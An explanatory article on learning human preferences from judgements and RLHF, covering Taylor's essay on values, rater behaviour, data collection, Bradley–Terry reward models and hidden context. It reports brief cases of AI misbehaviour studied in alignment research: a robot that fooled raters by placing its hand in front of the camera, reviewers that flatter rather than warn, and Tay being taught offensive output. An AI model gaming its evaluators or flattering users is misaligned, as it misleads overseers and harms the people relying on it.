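# Learning human preferences from judgements, and how judgements differ from what people want

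## The proposal to learn values from judgements, and the objection to it

Learning human preferences from judgements is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Developers collect many evaluations from people, such as ratings of an AI's answers or choices between two answers, and train a model called a preference predictor to predict how people would evaluate new cases. If developers then train another AI to score highly on the predictor, they call the predictor a reward model and the training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

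Learning values from judgements is appealing partly because people make judgements all the time, while nobody has a definition of human values that a programmer could type in. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook account of the method, describes how applications now often ask users for their preferences during everyday use, much as other technology products test a feature on a small share of their customers. Another argument draws on the record of machine learning. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, an essay that questions how hard human values are to capture, compares the task with drawing faces. A model that has learned from examples produces good faces, while a written specification produces poor ones. A model that had learned what human flourishing looks like across many scenarios should likewise come much closer to human values than a description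 written by hand, though the essay concedes that neither would match them exactly.

The objection is that a judgement and a want are different things, and that a model trained on judgements learns judgements.

### The exchange under Taylor's essay

Both the proposal and the objection appear in compact form in the comments under Jessica Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, an essay posted to the discussion forum LessWrong on 31 December 2023. The essay sets out why it might be hard to give a highly capable AI human values. One reason is that it is hard to make one agent pursue another's goals. An AI may divide the world into different concepts from the ones people use, so that a goal in human terms has no ready counterpart in its model of the world. Many wants also refer to whoever has them. Alice wants good food in her own stomach, so to serve that want, Bob has to feed her,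 not himself.

A commenter asked why human values should be hard to specify for a model that already has the relevant information, since developers can often teach a model a concept they cannot define. They train it on a broader task that includes the concept, then narrow the model down. Taylor asked in return what task would reward a system for reporting its true estimate of human values. Values are states of mind, so there are no known correct answers to check the reports against. Washing dishes without breaking them is easier to reward, because anyone can see whether the dishes are whole.

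The commenter thought that people can see a lot about values too, since children infer them, and guessed that one could extract them fairly directly by "gathering a large dataset of human preferences and predicting judgements".

Taylor accepted the proposal if "values" means what people would say about their values across situations, because it is reasonable to train a model to predict that. But Taylor thought that what people would say differs from what they want as agents, and that agentic humans (people who plan and act on aims of their own) would have motives to keep an AI that optimises for human approval from controlling the future.

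The commenter suggested predicting judgements, but Taylor's reply is about an AI that optimises for approval. A model can predict what people will say without anyone acting on its predictions. The danger Taylor describes arises only if developers turn the prediction into a target. RLHF does this, so the reply is relevant, but predictions can be accurate even if they make a bad target.

Another reader put the optimistic case more strongly, writing that large language models already represent human values well, as people express them in language, and that fine-tuning only has to give those concepts priority. Taylor replied that, for wants that refer back to the person who has them, the difficulty is specifying a goal that uses the AI's knowledge, which was never in doubt.

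Taylor ends the essay by saying that it describes highly capable general AI, and that the machine-learning systems of the day and their foreseeable larger versions are not examples. In the comments, Taylor saw little alignment problem in language models because they approximate human agency. Evidence from chatbots can therefore show how far people's judgements differ from what they want, but it bears only indirectly on a forecast about who controls the future.

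### Judgement, choice and motive in one example

Suppose a founder is about to open a meal-delivery company and asks two AI reviewers to assess her business plan. At the rate of spending the plan assumes, the cash runs out in month nine, before the forecast revenue arrives. One reviewer praises the plan and suggests small edits, and the other begins by warning her that the cash will run out. She gives the first a thumbs-up and the second a thumbs-down, and over the following weeks she keeps going back to the first. When a friend asks what she looks for in a reviewer, she says honesty. She has put her savings into the company and wants it to survive.

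| Term | Meaning | The founder |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | What a person says or marks when someone asks for an evaluation: a rating, a comparison, a verdict of right or wrong | Her thumbs-up and her thumbs-down |
| Approval | A favourable judgement of an AI's action or answer | Her thumbs-up for the praise |
| Stated preference | What a person says they prefer when someone asks | "An honest reviewer" |
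| Revealed preference | The preference an observer reads off from a choice that has consequences for the person | She returns to the reviewer that praises |
| Motive | The aim that drives a person's planning and action, whether or not they say it or would endorse it | A business that survives |

Actions don't always reveal motives better than words do, so the common remedy of watching what people do when we doubt what they say can fail. It fails here because her repeated choice agrees with her thumbs-up, and both point away from the aim she is working for. Her remark to her friend comes closest to that aim, even though she gave up nothing to make it.

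Someone who wants her company to survive might keep consulting the unhelpful reviewer for either of two reasons, and the same thumbs-up ratings would be consistent with both. She may simply believe the praise, in which case she is making a mistake and would change reviewers once she saw the bank balance in month nine. Or she may also want to feel competent, and the praise makes her feel that way every evening. Then her two motives conflict, and "what she wants" has no single answer for a model to learn.

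A thumbs-up also doesn't show what the person liked about an answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that a reward model combines many features of an answer into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length. That number also reflects the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the framing of the question. The founder's thumbs-up could mean that the analysis was right, that the tone was kind, or that the answer was short.

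If the plan had been sound, the praise would have been accurate and her approval would have matched her interest. The problem arises when the pleasing answer differs from the useful one and she cannot tell, or does not care to find out, which she has received.

### Rival definitions of human values

Taylor's side of the dispute rests on a definition. In *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, human values are what certain parts of the brain aim at, namely "one or more approximate expected utility maximizers". An expected utility maximiser assigns a number, a utility, to each possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting every outcome by its probability:

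$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, *P(o | a)* is the probability the agent assigns to that outcome if it takes the action, and *U(o)* is how much the agent values the outcome. An approximate maximiser does this imperfectly, using shortcuts.

Suppose the founder assigns a utility of 1 to her company's survival and 0 to its failure. She believes the company has a 60% chance of surviving if she launches now and a 50% chance if she waits to raise more money, so she launches. The true chance if she launches now is 20%. She still wants the company to survive above all else, but her probability estimate is wrong. An observer who assumed her beliefs were accurate would see her choose a 20% chance of survival over a 50% chance and conclude that she cares little whether the company survives. This is why Taylor doubts that predicting behaviour is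 enough and points to inverse planning, which infers a person's goals by finding those that would make their actions sensible given their beliefs.

Taylor presents the picture of the brain as a working assumption, calling it problematic in some ways and leaving the details to psychology and neuroscience. Taylor leaves open whether a person has one utility function or several, but assumes that these functions depend significantly on human evolutionary history. Some of Taylor's readers dispute this second assumption and think learning plays a much larger part.

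Taylor prefers the maximisers to the person's own account because of preference falsification, the misreporting of one's preferences under social pressure. Children learn what they are supposed to say about values. Upbringing may also shape inner aims, but Taylor expects it to shape speech more, since an aim that drives action is harder to fake. In the comments, Taylor allowed that "wants" might have been a better word than "values", and thought the wider debate should have spoken of preferences.

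The essay also tests whether an AI's goal is good by considering the best possible world according to that goal and judging how desirable it is by human values. If the AI's goal is to collect the founder's thumbs-ups, the best world is one with a great many of them. Whether her company is still in business in that world depends entirely on how she gives them.

A different definition came up in the comments on a post by Matthew Barnett, who had argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, marked substantial progress on learning values from data. One commenter thought that the two sides of the debate meant different things by human values. Barnett's side meant whatever people answer when asked about their values or about what they would do in various situations. The other side, which the commenter identified with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that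 has long warned about advanced AI, meant roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, calls this outcome of idealised reflection coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can describe values in the first sense, as can an ordinary person, but finding values in the second sense would take moral deliberation and new concepts, which the commenter considered comparable to original science and far beyond GPT-4.

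The founder's answers, in Barnett's sense, are already on record. Her values in the idealised sense are what she would care about after years of reflection, when she might decide that she never wanted to run a company. Taylor's definition differs from both because it concerns what she wants now, as she is. An AI could satisfy her values in any one of these senses without satisfying them in the other two.

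If people who reflect end up with different values, "the outcome of idealised reflection" does not name a single target. A comment under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that all human values can be expected to converge on a single point after reflection, and the commenter under Barnett's post was unsure that the definition describes anything coherent. Taylor's definition has a milder form of this problem, since it allows several maximisers in one person's head and some selfish divergence between people. But it at least refers to something that exists today and that researchers could in principle find.

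One reader of Taylor's essay observed that people who say they value a peaceful, stable society may carry maximisers that work on the scale of the individual, the family or the local group. Taylor answered that the maximisers' values were the relevant ones. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) similarly distinguishes what people themselves value from "Goodness", meaning the claims about what is good that spread through a culture. The two overlap heavily, and deep loving connection is a large part of both, according to the essay. A reader objected that much of Goodness is how a society gets its members to cooperate, so it helps other people get what they want, and that someone who drops it while everyone else keeps it gains at their expense. The author replied that cooperation is only one way such claims spread, and that other ways serve people less well.

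The reader's point is a reason to learn from judgements. An AI that served only the founder's motive might help her hide the month-nine problem from her investors. If someone asked her whether that was right, she would probably say no, and her answer would protect people her motive ignores. Social pressure adds both distortion and consideration for others to a judgement, and a predictor that fits the judgements will learn both.

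Some people would avoid the question of definition. A reviewer of Taylor's essay argued that many of the more optimistic researchers do not plan to give AI human values. They would have it follow instructions and accept correction, which is simpler to define and leaves room to repair mistakes. This approach helps the founder if she tells the AI to look for the flaw in her plan and heeds what it finds, but it helps less if she corrects the AI for being discouraging.

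### Three questions inside the dispute

The argument between Taylor and the commenter contains three questions that evidence can address separately.

*Can a model predict human judgements in cases it has not seen?* The commenter assumed that it can, and Taylor did not deny it. This is the easiest of the three questions to test, because researchers can show people the new cases and compare their judgements with the model's predictions.

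The choice of definition matters most for whether judgements match what people want. If values are people's answers, the two match by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If values are motives, whether they match is a question of fact, and the answer can vary from one subject to another. People may judge accurately when the result is in front of them, as with clean dishes, and badly when it is nine months away. Measuring the gap requires evidence of the motive that is independent of the judgement, and Taylor's point about the missing answer key is that such evidence is hard to get.

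Taylor's essay uses "human values" as a label for whatever agentic and relatively unconstrained people would care about, so it is nearly true by definition that such people would prefer an AI aligned with human values. Whether people would oppose an AI that optimises for their approval is an open question, because they can have a reason to object without noticing it. The founder has as good a reason as anyone, but she has not noticed it and still gives the reviewer a thumbs-up.

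## Collecting the judgements

A preference predictor learns from the answers its developers collect, which depend on whom they ask, how and when. The founder gave her AI reviewer a thumbs-up in the first weeks. If someone had asked her for a written comment instead, or asked her again in month ten, she might have judged the same advice differently.

### Comparisons, ratings and free text

Most collectors ask raters to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. They do this because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book. Many collectors use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Others use an eight-point scale with no tie option, so raters have to choose. Developers often discard the strength of the preference and train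 on a plain "A" or "B".

A comparison only shows which of two answers a rater liked more, and both may be wrong. If neither reviewer had noticed that the founder's cash runs out, her choice between them wouldn't reveal the problem. Ratings on an absolute scale can show that both answers are poor, but two people with the same opinion of an answer may score it 70 and 50. Free text provides the most information. The founder could write that she liked the reviewer's tone and assumed it had checked the cash flow, which her thumbs-up didn't show. But written feedback is harder to collect and to train on, and developers have explored it less.

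The format of the question can reverse the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites older psychological experiments in which people chose A over B when they compared the two directly, but gave B the higher score when they rated each one. It also cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the spread of answers. A scale without a middle option may therefore record preferences that the raters don't have.

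### Who judges, and when

Collectors can ask raters to judge one answer or a whole conversation. According to Lambert, they usually ask only about the last answer. Some ask at every turn and continue the conversation with the answer the rater preferred. Both methods can miss a fault that builds up slowly, such as ten encouraging replies that never mention the user's bank balance. Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, since that is the person an AI would flatter. Someone else might judge more impartially, but it is hard to pause a live conversation to get their judgement.

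Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Developers buy it through specialised companies and agree on long written instructions with them. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers expect to throw out more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want.

Ordinary users cost less and have a stake in the answer, but they are harder to check. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and "gold standard" questions, to which the collector already knows the answer, are infeasible with anonymous users. It instead uses performance gaps between models to judge which users' votes to trust. This risks mistaking a user with sincere but unusual tastes for a careless one.

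Waiting until the consequences are known would help the founder most, since by month ten she would know which reviewer had been right. But preference data works best when it covers answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. A judgement that takes nine months would arrive long after a six-week contract had ended, and probably after the developers had moved on to another model. Collectors therefore have a reason to prefer immediate judgements, which are the most likely to miss a delayed harm.

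### PRISM and more recent datasets

PRISM, a public dataset presented in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), records who the raters were and what they saw. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people in November and December 2023 through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full dataset still skews towards White, Western and educated people.

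Participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how an AI should behave, which lets researchers compare what people say with how they rate responses. They then held six conversations with language models drawn from a pool of 21. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two had to be about something that people in their community, culture or country disagree about.

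Up to four models answered the opening prompt. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. System prompts included a 50-word limit on answers, because length can sway raters. At the end, participants rated the reasons for their choice and wrote a comment, 29 words long on average. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers.

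Kirk and colleagues gave people no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted them to apply their own standards. They preferred ratings to comparisons because ratings show how strongly someone feels, and because a researcher can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They accepted that ratings are noisier and harder to compare between people.

The choice of raters and topics changed which model ranked highest. Random groups of 100 participants did not settle on a clear favourite among the ten leading models. One model, zephyr-7b, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice among the models on screen. Kirk and colleagues also caution that people's preferences can run against their own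 interests when they are short-sighted or lack information, as in the founder's case.

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer series, which includes HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), as the largest recent release of human preferences for language models. PluriHarms (2026) is a dataset with a narrower purpose. Its raters score the harmfulness of prompts, rather than of AI answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

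### Changing how people answer

The wording of a question can affect whether raters apply a standard ("Which is better?") or consult their own aims ("Which would you want?"). This matters because RLHF has to assume a rule for how a person's goals produce their answers. If that rule is wrong, a developer can infer the wrong goals from honest answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer so that their answers fit the assumed rule.

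Their subjects watched pairs of short routes in a computer game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. Two of the rules they studied were these:

- *Partial return* adds up the points the vehicle earns on the stretch of route shown.
- *Regret* measures how many points the vehicle's moves have thrown away, compared with the best possible play.

Suppose each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1. Route B goes three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. A rater who follows partial return prefers A. But after route A, the vehicle needs eight more moves to reach the goal and will finish with −1 − 8 + 50 = 41 points. After route B, it needs two more and will finish with −3 − 2 + 50 = 45. If route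 B is the best possible play, route A has a regret of 4 and route B has none, so a rater who follows regret prefers B.

The researchers taught all the subjects the point values beforehand, so they knew what the subjects were supposed to want, which someone collecting judgements normally doesn't. They could therefore measure how closely the answers followed each rule. They then tried three interventions: showing the relevant figure beside each route, training people to use a rule, and changing only the wording of the question. The table gives the effect of each compared with a control group. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had no effect.

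| Intervention | Subjects per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure on screen | 39–43 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | Yes (*p* < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (*p* < 0.01) | No meaningful difference |
| Wording only | 9 | Small (*p* < 0.05) | Not significant |

In the wording experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which favours partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which favours regret. In a version of the game with random teleports, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make people weigh where a route was likely to lead. It shifted answers significantly towards regret, but not towards the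 intended rule. Rewording a question therefore may not move answers in the intended direction.

The interventions usually helped the algorithm learn goals that led to good play. The clearest exception was training people to follow partial return in the original game, which made their answers fit that rule better but led to worse learned goals. The groups were small except in the experiment that showed figures on screen, and showing those figures requires the information that RLHF is meant to discover.

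Even without special instruction, subjects' judgements followed regret more closely than partial return. They seem to have judged decisions more than immediate gains, but they were judging a game in which they could see the goal on the map. The founder could not foresee month nine from the reviewer's answer, so asking her which reviewer showed better judgement might not have changed her verdict.

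### Answering as a teacher

People also answer differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

The analysis of the first experiment covered 213 people, who each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this during play. These participants rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did (*p* = 0.01), but the two groups treated fairer offers alike. In a second experiment, participants also rejected unfair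 offers more often when only other people would meet the AI.

The participants gave up money to teach fairness, but very little. Their bonus was 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them a 1-in-24 chance of 15 cents. The experiment shows that people change their behaviour when it costs them almost nothing, but it doesn't measure how much they would pay to do so.

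*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same pattern. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a WashU news report, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers more often when they came back, even after learning that their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the behaviour had become habitual.

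A developer could treat the extra rejections as a distorted record of what people accept in ordinary life, which would lead an AI to overestimate how often people turn down a poor offer. But the participants may have been expressing a sincere view about how an AI should treat people. In that case, the answers they gave as teachers would be better training data for an AI that makes offers, but worse for one that predicts how people respond to offers.

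### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who cares how the resulting AI behaves can also misreport their preferences to influence it. Suppose a developer asks three people how blunt an AI reviewer should be, from 0 to 100, and sets its bluntness to the average of their answers. Each person wants the setting to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
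| All answer honestly | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Ana exaggerates | 100 | 40 | 20 | 53 |
| All answer strategically | 100 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Ana reports 100, which moves the setting from 40 to 53, closer to the 60 she wants. If Carla responds with 0 and Ben with 20, the setting returns to 40, and none of them can get a setting they prefer by changing only their own answer. The AI is as blunt as if everyone had answered honestly, but all three scores are false. A predictor trained on them would predict that Ana wants no tact at all.

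If the developer had used the middle score instead of the average, Ana would have gained nothing by exaggerating, because the middle score would be Ben's 40 whether she reported 60 or 100.

Comparisons don't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because developers infer the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose one kind of answer. Someone who slightly prefers blunt answers might honestly pick them 60% of the time, but can make the preference look strong by picking them every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of RLHF with anonymous raters, overstating preferences always benefits a rater, and there is no best amount of exaggeration. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related weakness. When raters differ in ways the developer can't see, RLHF behaves like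 a Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

Strategic raters can also pretend to dislike a quality. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two qualities, here called candour and warmth. Rater 1 values only candour and rater 2 only warmth. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of candour and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A's total value is ½ + ½ = 1 and B's is ¾, so the developer picks A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like candour, A appears to be worth nothing to them. A's total falls to ½ and B wins, so rater 1 gets ¾ instead of ½ and rater 2 gets nothing.

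A method is strategy-proof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing RLHF methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategy-proof, and that for one such method a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But they also prove that, with *k* raters, any strategy-proof method can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the total benefit the raters would get from the best policy.

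The proof treats RLHF as a form of voting. By a classic theorem, a strategy-proof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. In the first case, everyone else may want the opposite, and in the second, both options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategy-proof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the AI's behaviour, and picks the policy that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining error. Leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, two bounds describe its performance:

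$$\text{gain from misreporting} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss against the best policy} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ and κ* are larger when a rater's examples cover the relevant policies poorly. More comparisons per rater reduce both the incentive to lie and the loss. More raters reduce the first part of the loss but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same.

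The method avoids the 1/*k* limit by assuming that developers can adjust every feature independently. Each feature can then be decided by a separate vote like the one on bluntness, where the median works. The guarantee no longer applies if, for example, more candour in a language model tends to mean less warmth. The proofs also assume that a rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

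Paying for truthful answers is another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes that reward honest opinions even when nobody can check them against a known answer. In the simplest schemes, people earn money when their answers agree. But a rater with an unusual view then earns more by reporting what others are likely to say, which is close to the preference falsification that worried Taylor. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

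These proofs don't establish how often people answer strategically in ordinary data collection. A paid rater who is one of thousands has little reason to do so. Users who care about the outcome and act together are a more realistic concern. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours.

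### Checks a collector can run

Disagreement between raters is the easiest warning sign to find, but it may mean either that they want different things or that they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so asking them the same question again won't reveal the problem. Whoever collects the judgements has to ask the raters what they thought the word meant.

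Repeated ratings can show whether a rater has a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and found 683 pairs. In 136 (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Some of this variation may come from PRISM's design, since a reply can look better or worse depending on the other answers on the screen.

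The collector can also detect drift by repeating the same item early and late in a session. Two findings suggest that answers may drift. In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who had learned the harder regret rule and then moved to a new game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. The habit that Treiman and colleagues found suggests that an earlier task can also affect later answers, even after the instructions change.

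A collector can test whether wording affects judgements by asking for the same thing in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of 281 cases, the same rater's harm scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different technical terms. These two scores would be a poor basis for judging that person's values, but they show that the rater may not have understood one of the requests.

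Filtering raters on consistency alone could favour those who judge harm more severely. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Consistent raters may be more careful, but someone who scores almost everything near 100 will also look consistent, because the scale leaves them little room to vary.

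## Fitting a predictor to the judgements

Raters see only a tiny share of the answers an AI could give. Developers use their comparisons to fit a model that scores answers, so that the answer a rater chose tends to score higher than the one it was compared with. The model can then score answers that nobody has judged.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If answer A has the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B has the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers A is

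$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins about 95%.

Suppose raters prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 62 of 100. The first result implies that A scores ln(73/27), or about 1.0, higher than B, and the second that B scores ln(62/38), or about 0.5, higher than C. A therefore scores about 1.5 higher than C, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If raters then chose A over C only 60 times in 100, no set of three scores could fit all the results exactly, and the fitted scores would be a compromise between them.

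Developers find the scores by minimising a loss, a number that grows when the model gives a low probability to the choices raters made:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln P(\text{chosen answer} \succ \text{rejected answer})$$

In the 100 comparisons of A and B, the average loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.58 if A is one point ahead, and 0.86 if A is three points ahead. The one-point gap is best because it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, as they did. A three-point gap is worse than no gap because the model would give A a probability of about 95%, but raters chose B 27 times.

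For a language model, a neural network takes the prompt and the answer as input and outputs the score. Developers adjust the network to reduce the loss on the answers that raters compared, which also changes its scores for other answers.

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same, so a score of zero doesn't mark an acceptable answer, and the answer with the highest score may still be bad.

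The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably raters choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much they care. If all 100 raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the best-fitting gap is infinite. But a warning that would save the founder's company might win only 73 of 100 comparisons, which gives a gap of one point. Developers can keep the gaps finite by penalizing large scores.

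### From backflips to language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method prominent. The researchers trained AI to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The predictor kept learning from their choices while the AI practised behaviour that earned high predicted scores and the software sent the contractors new pairs of clips. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

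Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of the standard robot tasks. Between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough to learn most of the tasks they tried. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing their own formula for a backflip, and it produced a clumsier flip.

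Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The contractors wanted a successful grasp but approved of a picture that looked like one. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

The amount of data has since grown. According to The RLHF Book, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Some developers now skip the separate predictor and train the AI directly on the pairs, usually with a method that still assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

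Preference training has also become one stage among several. By 2026, developers were training models on mathematics and code with rewards for answers that a computer can check, and some were training around ten specialist models before merging their skills into one. Preference data mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define, so the predictor is left with questions where it is hard to check whether raters approved of the right thing.

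### Raters who want different things

A single score per answer works well if raters want the same things and differ only by occasional mistakes. But suppose they fall into two groups that want different things, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer.

| Raters | Value of X to them | Value of Y to them | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | X |
| 40% | 0 | 10 | Y |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 | X wins 60% of comparisons |

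The predictor gives X the higher score, although Y provides more than six times as much value on average. The comparisons record that the minority chose Y, but not that the choice mattered ten times as much to them.

The example depends on raters never making mistakes. If each rater chose with the noise that Bradley–Terry assumes, people in the majority, who only slightly prefer X, would pick it only 73% of the time, while those in the minority would almost always pick Y. Y would then win 56% of comparisons. A predictor can therefore learn how strongly people feel, but only if people with weak preferences choose less consistently.

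Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, which is information that affects a rater's choice but that the predictor never receives. It may be the rater's identity or mood, or the standard the collector asked them to apply. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the money.

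Their main result is a precise version of the previous section's comparison to a Borda count. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the predictor ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. An answer's rank can therefore depend on which other answers the collector included.

Adding an answer Z to the example shows this. The majority ranks the answers X, Y, Z, and the minority ranks them Y, Z, X. X beats Y and Z 60% of the time each, for an average of 60%. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, for an average of 70%. Y now gets the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

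Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method of scoring answers from comparisons alone will, in some cases, fail to rank them by their average value, even with unlimited data. The table shows why. If Y were worth 0.1 to the minority instead of 10, they would still choose it every time, so the data would be the same. But Y's average value would fall to 0.04, and X would be the better answer.

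If hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting the value of every answer in the same random way, the predictor usually still ranks answers by their average value. Tired or careless raters are therefore a smaller worry than raters whose needs differ from one another.

Average value may be the wrong goal. It requires a common scale for different people's wants, and it can favour whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) separates the problem of how to combine raters who disagree from the problem of predicting judgements of new answers. Research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on prediction, but a predictor could do that perfectly and still combine people's preferences in a way that few of them would accept.

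Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to fix this by having the predictor give each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each. Developers can take a wide range as a warning that something they haven't recorded is affecting the judgements. The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They didn't give the predictor the criterion used for each comparison. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick an AI into producing harmful content, and counted how often it preferred the harmful answer.

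| Predictor | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using a pessimistic estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

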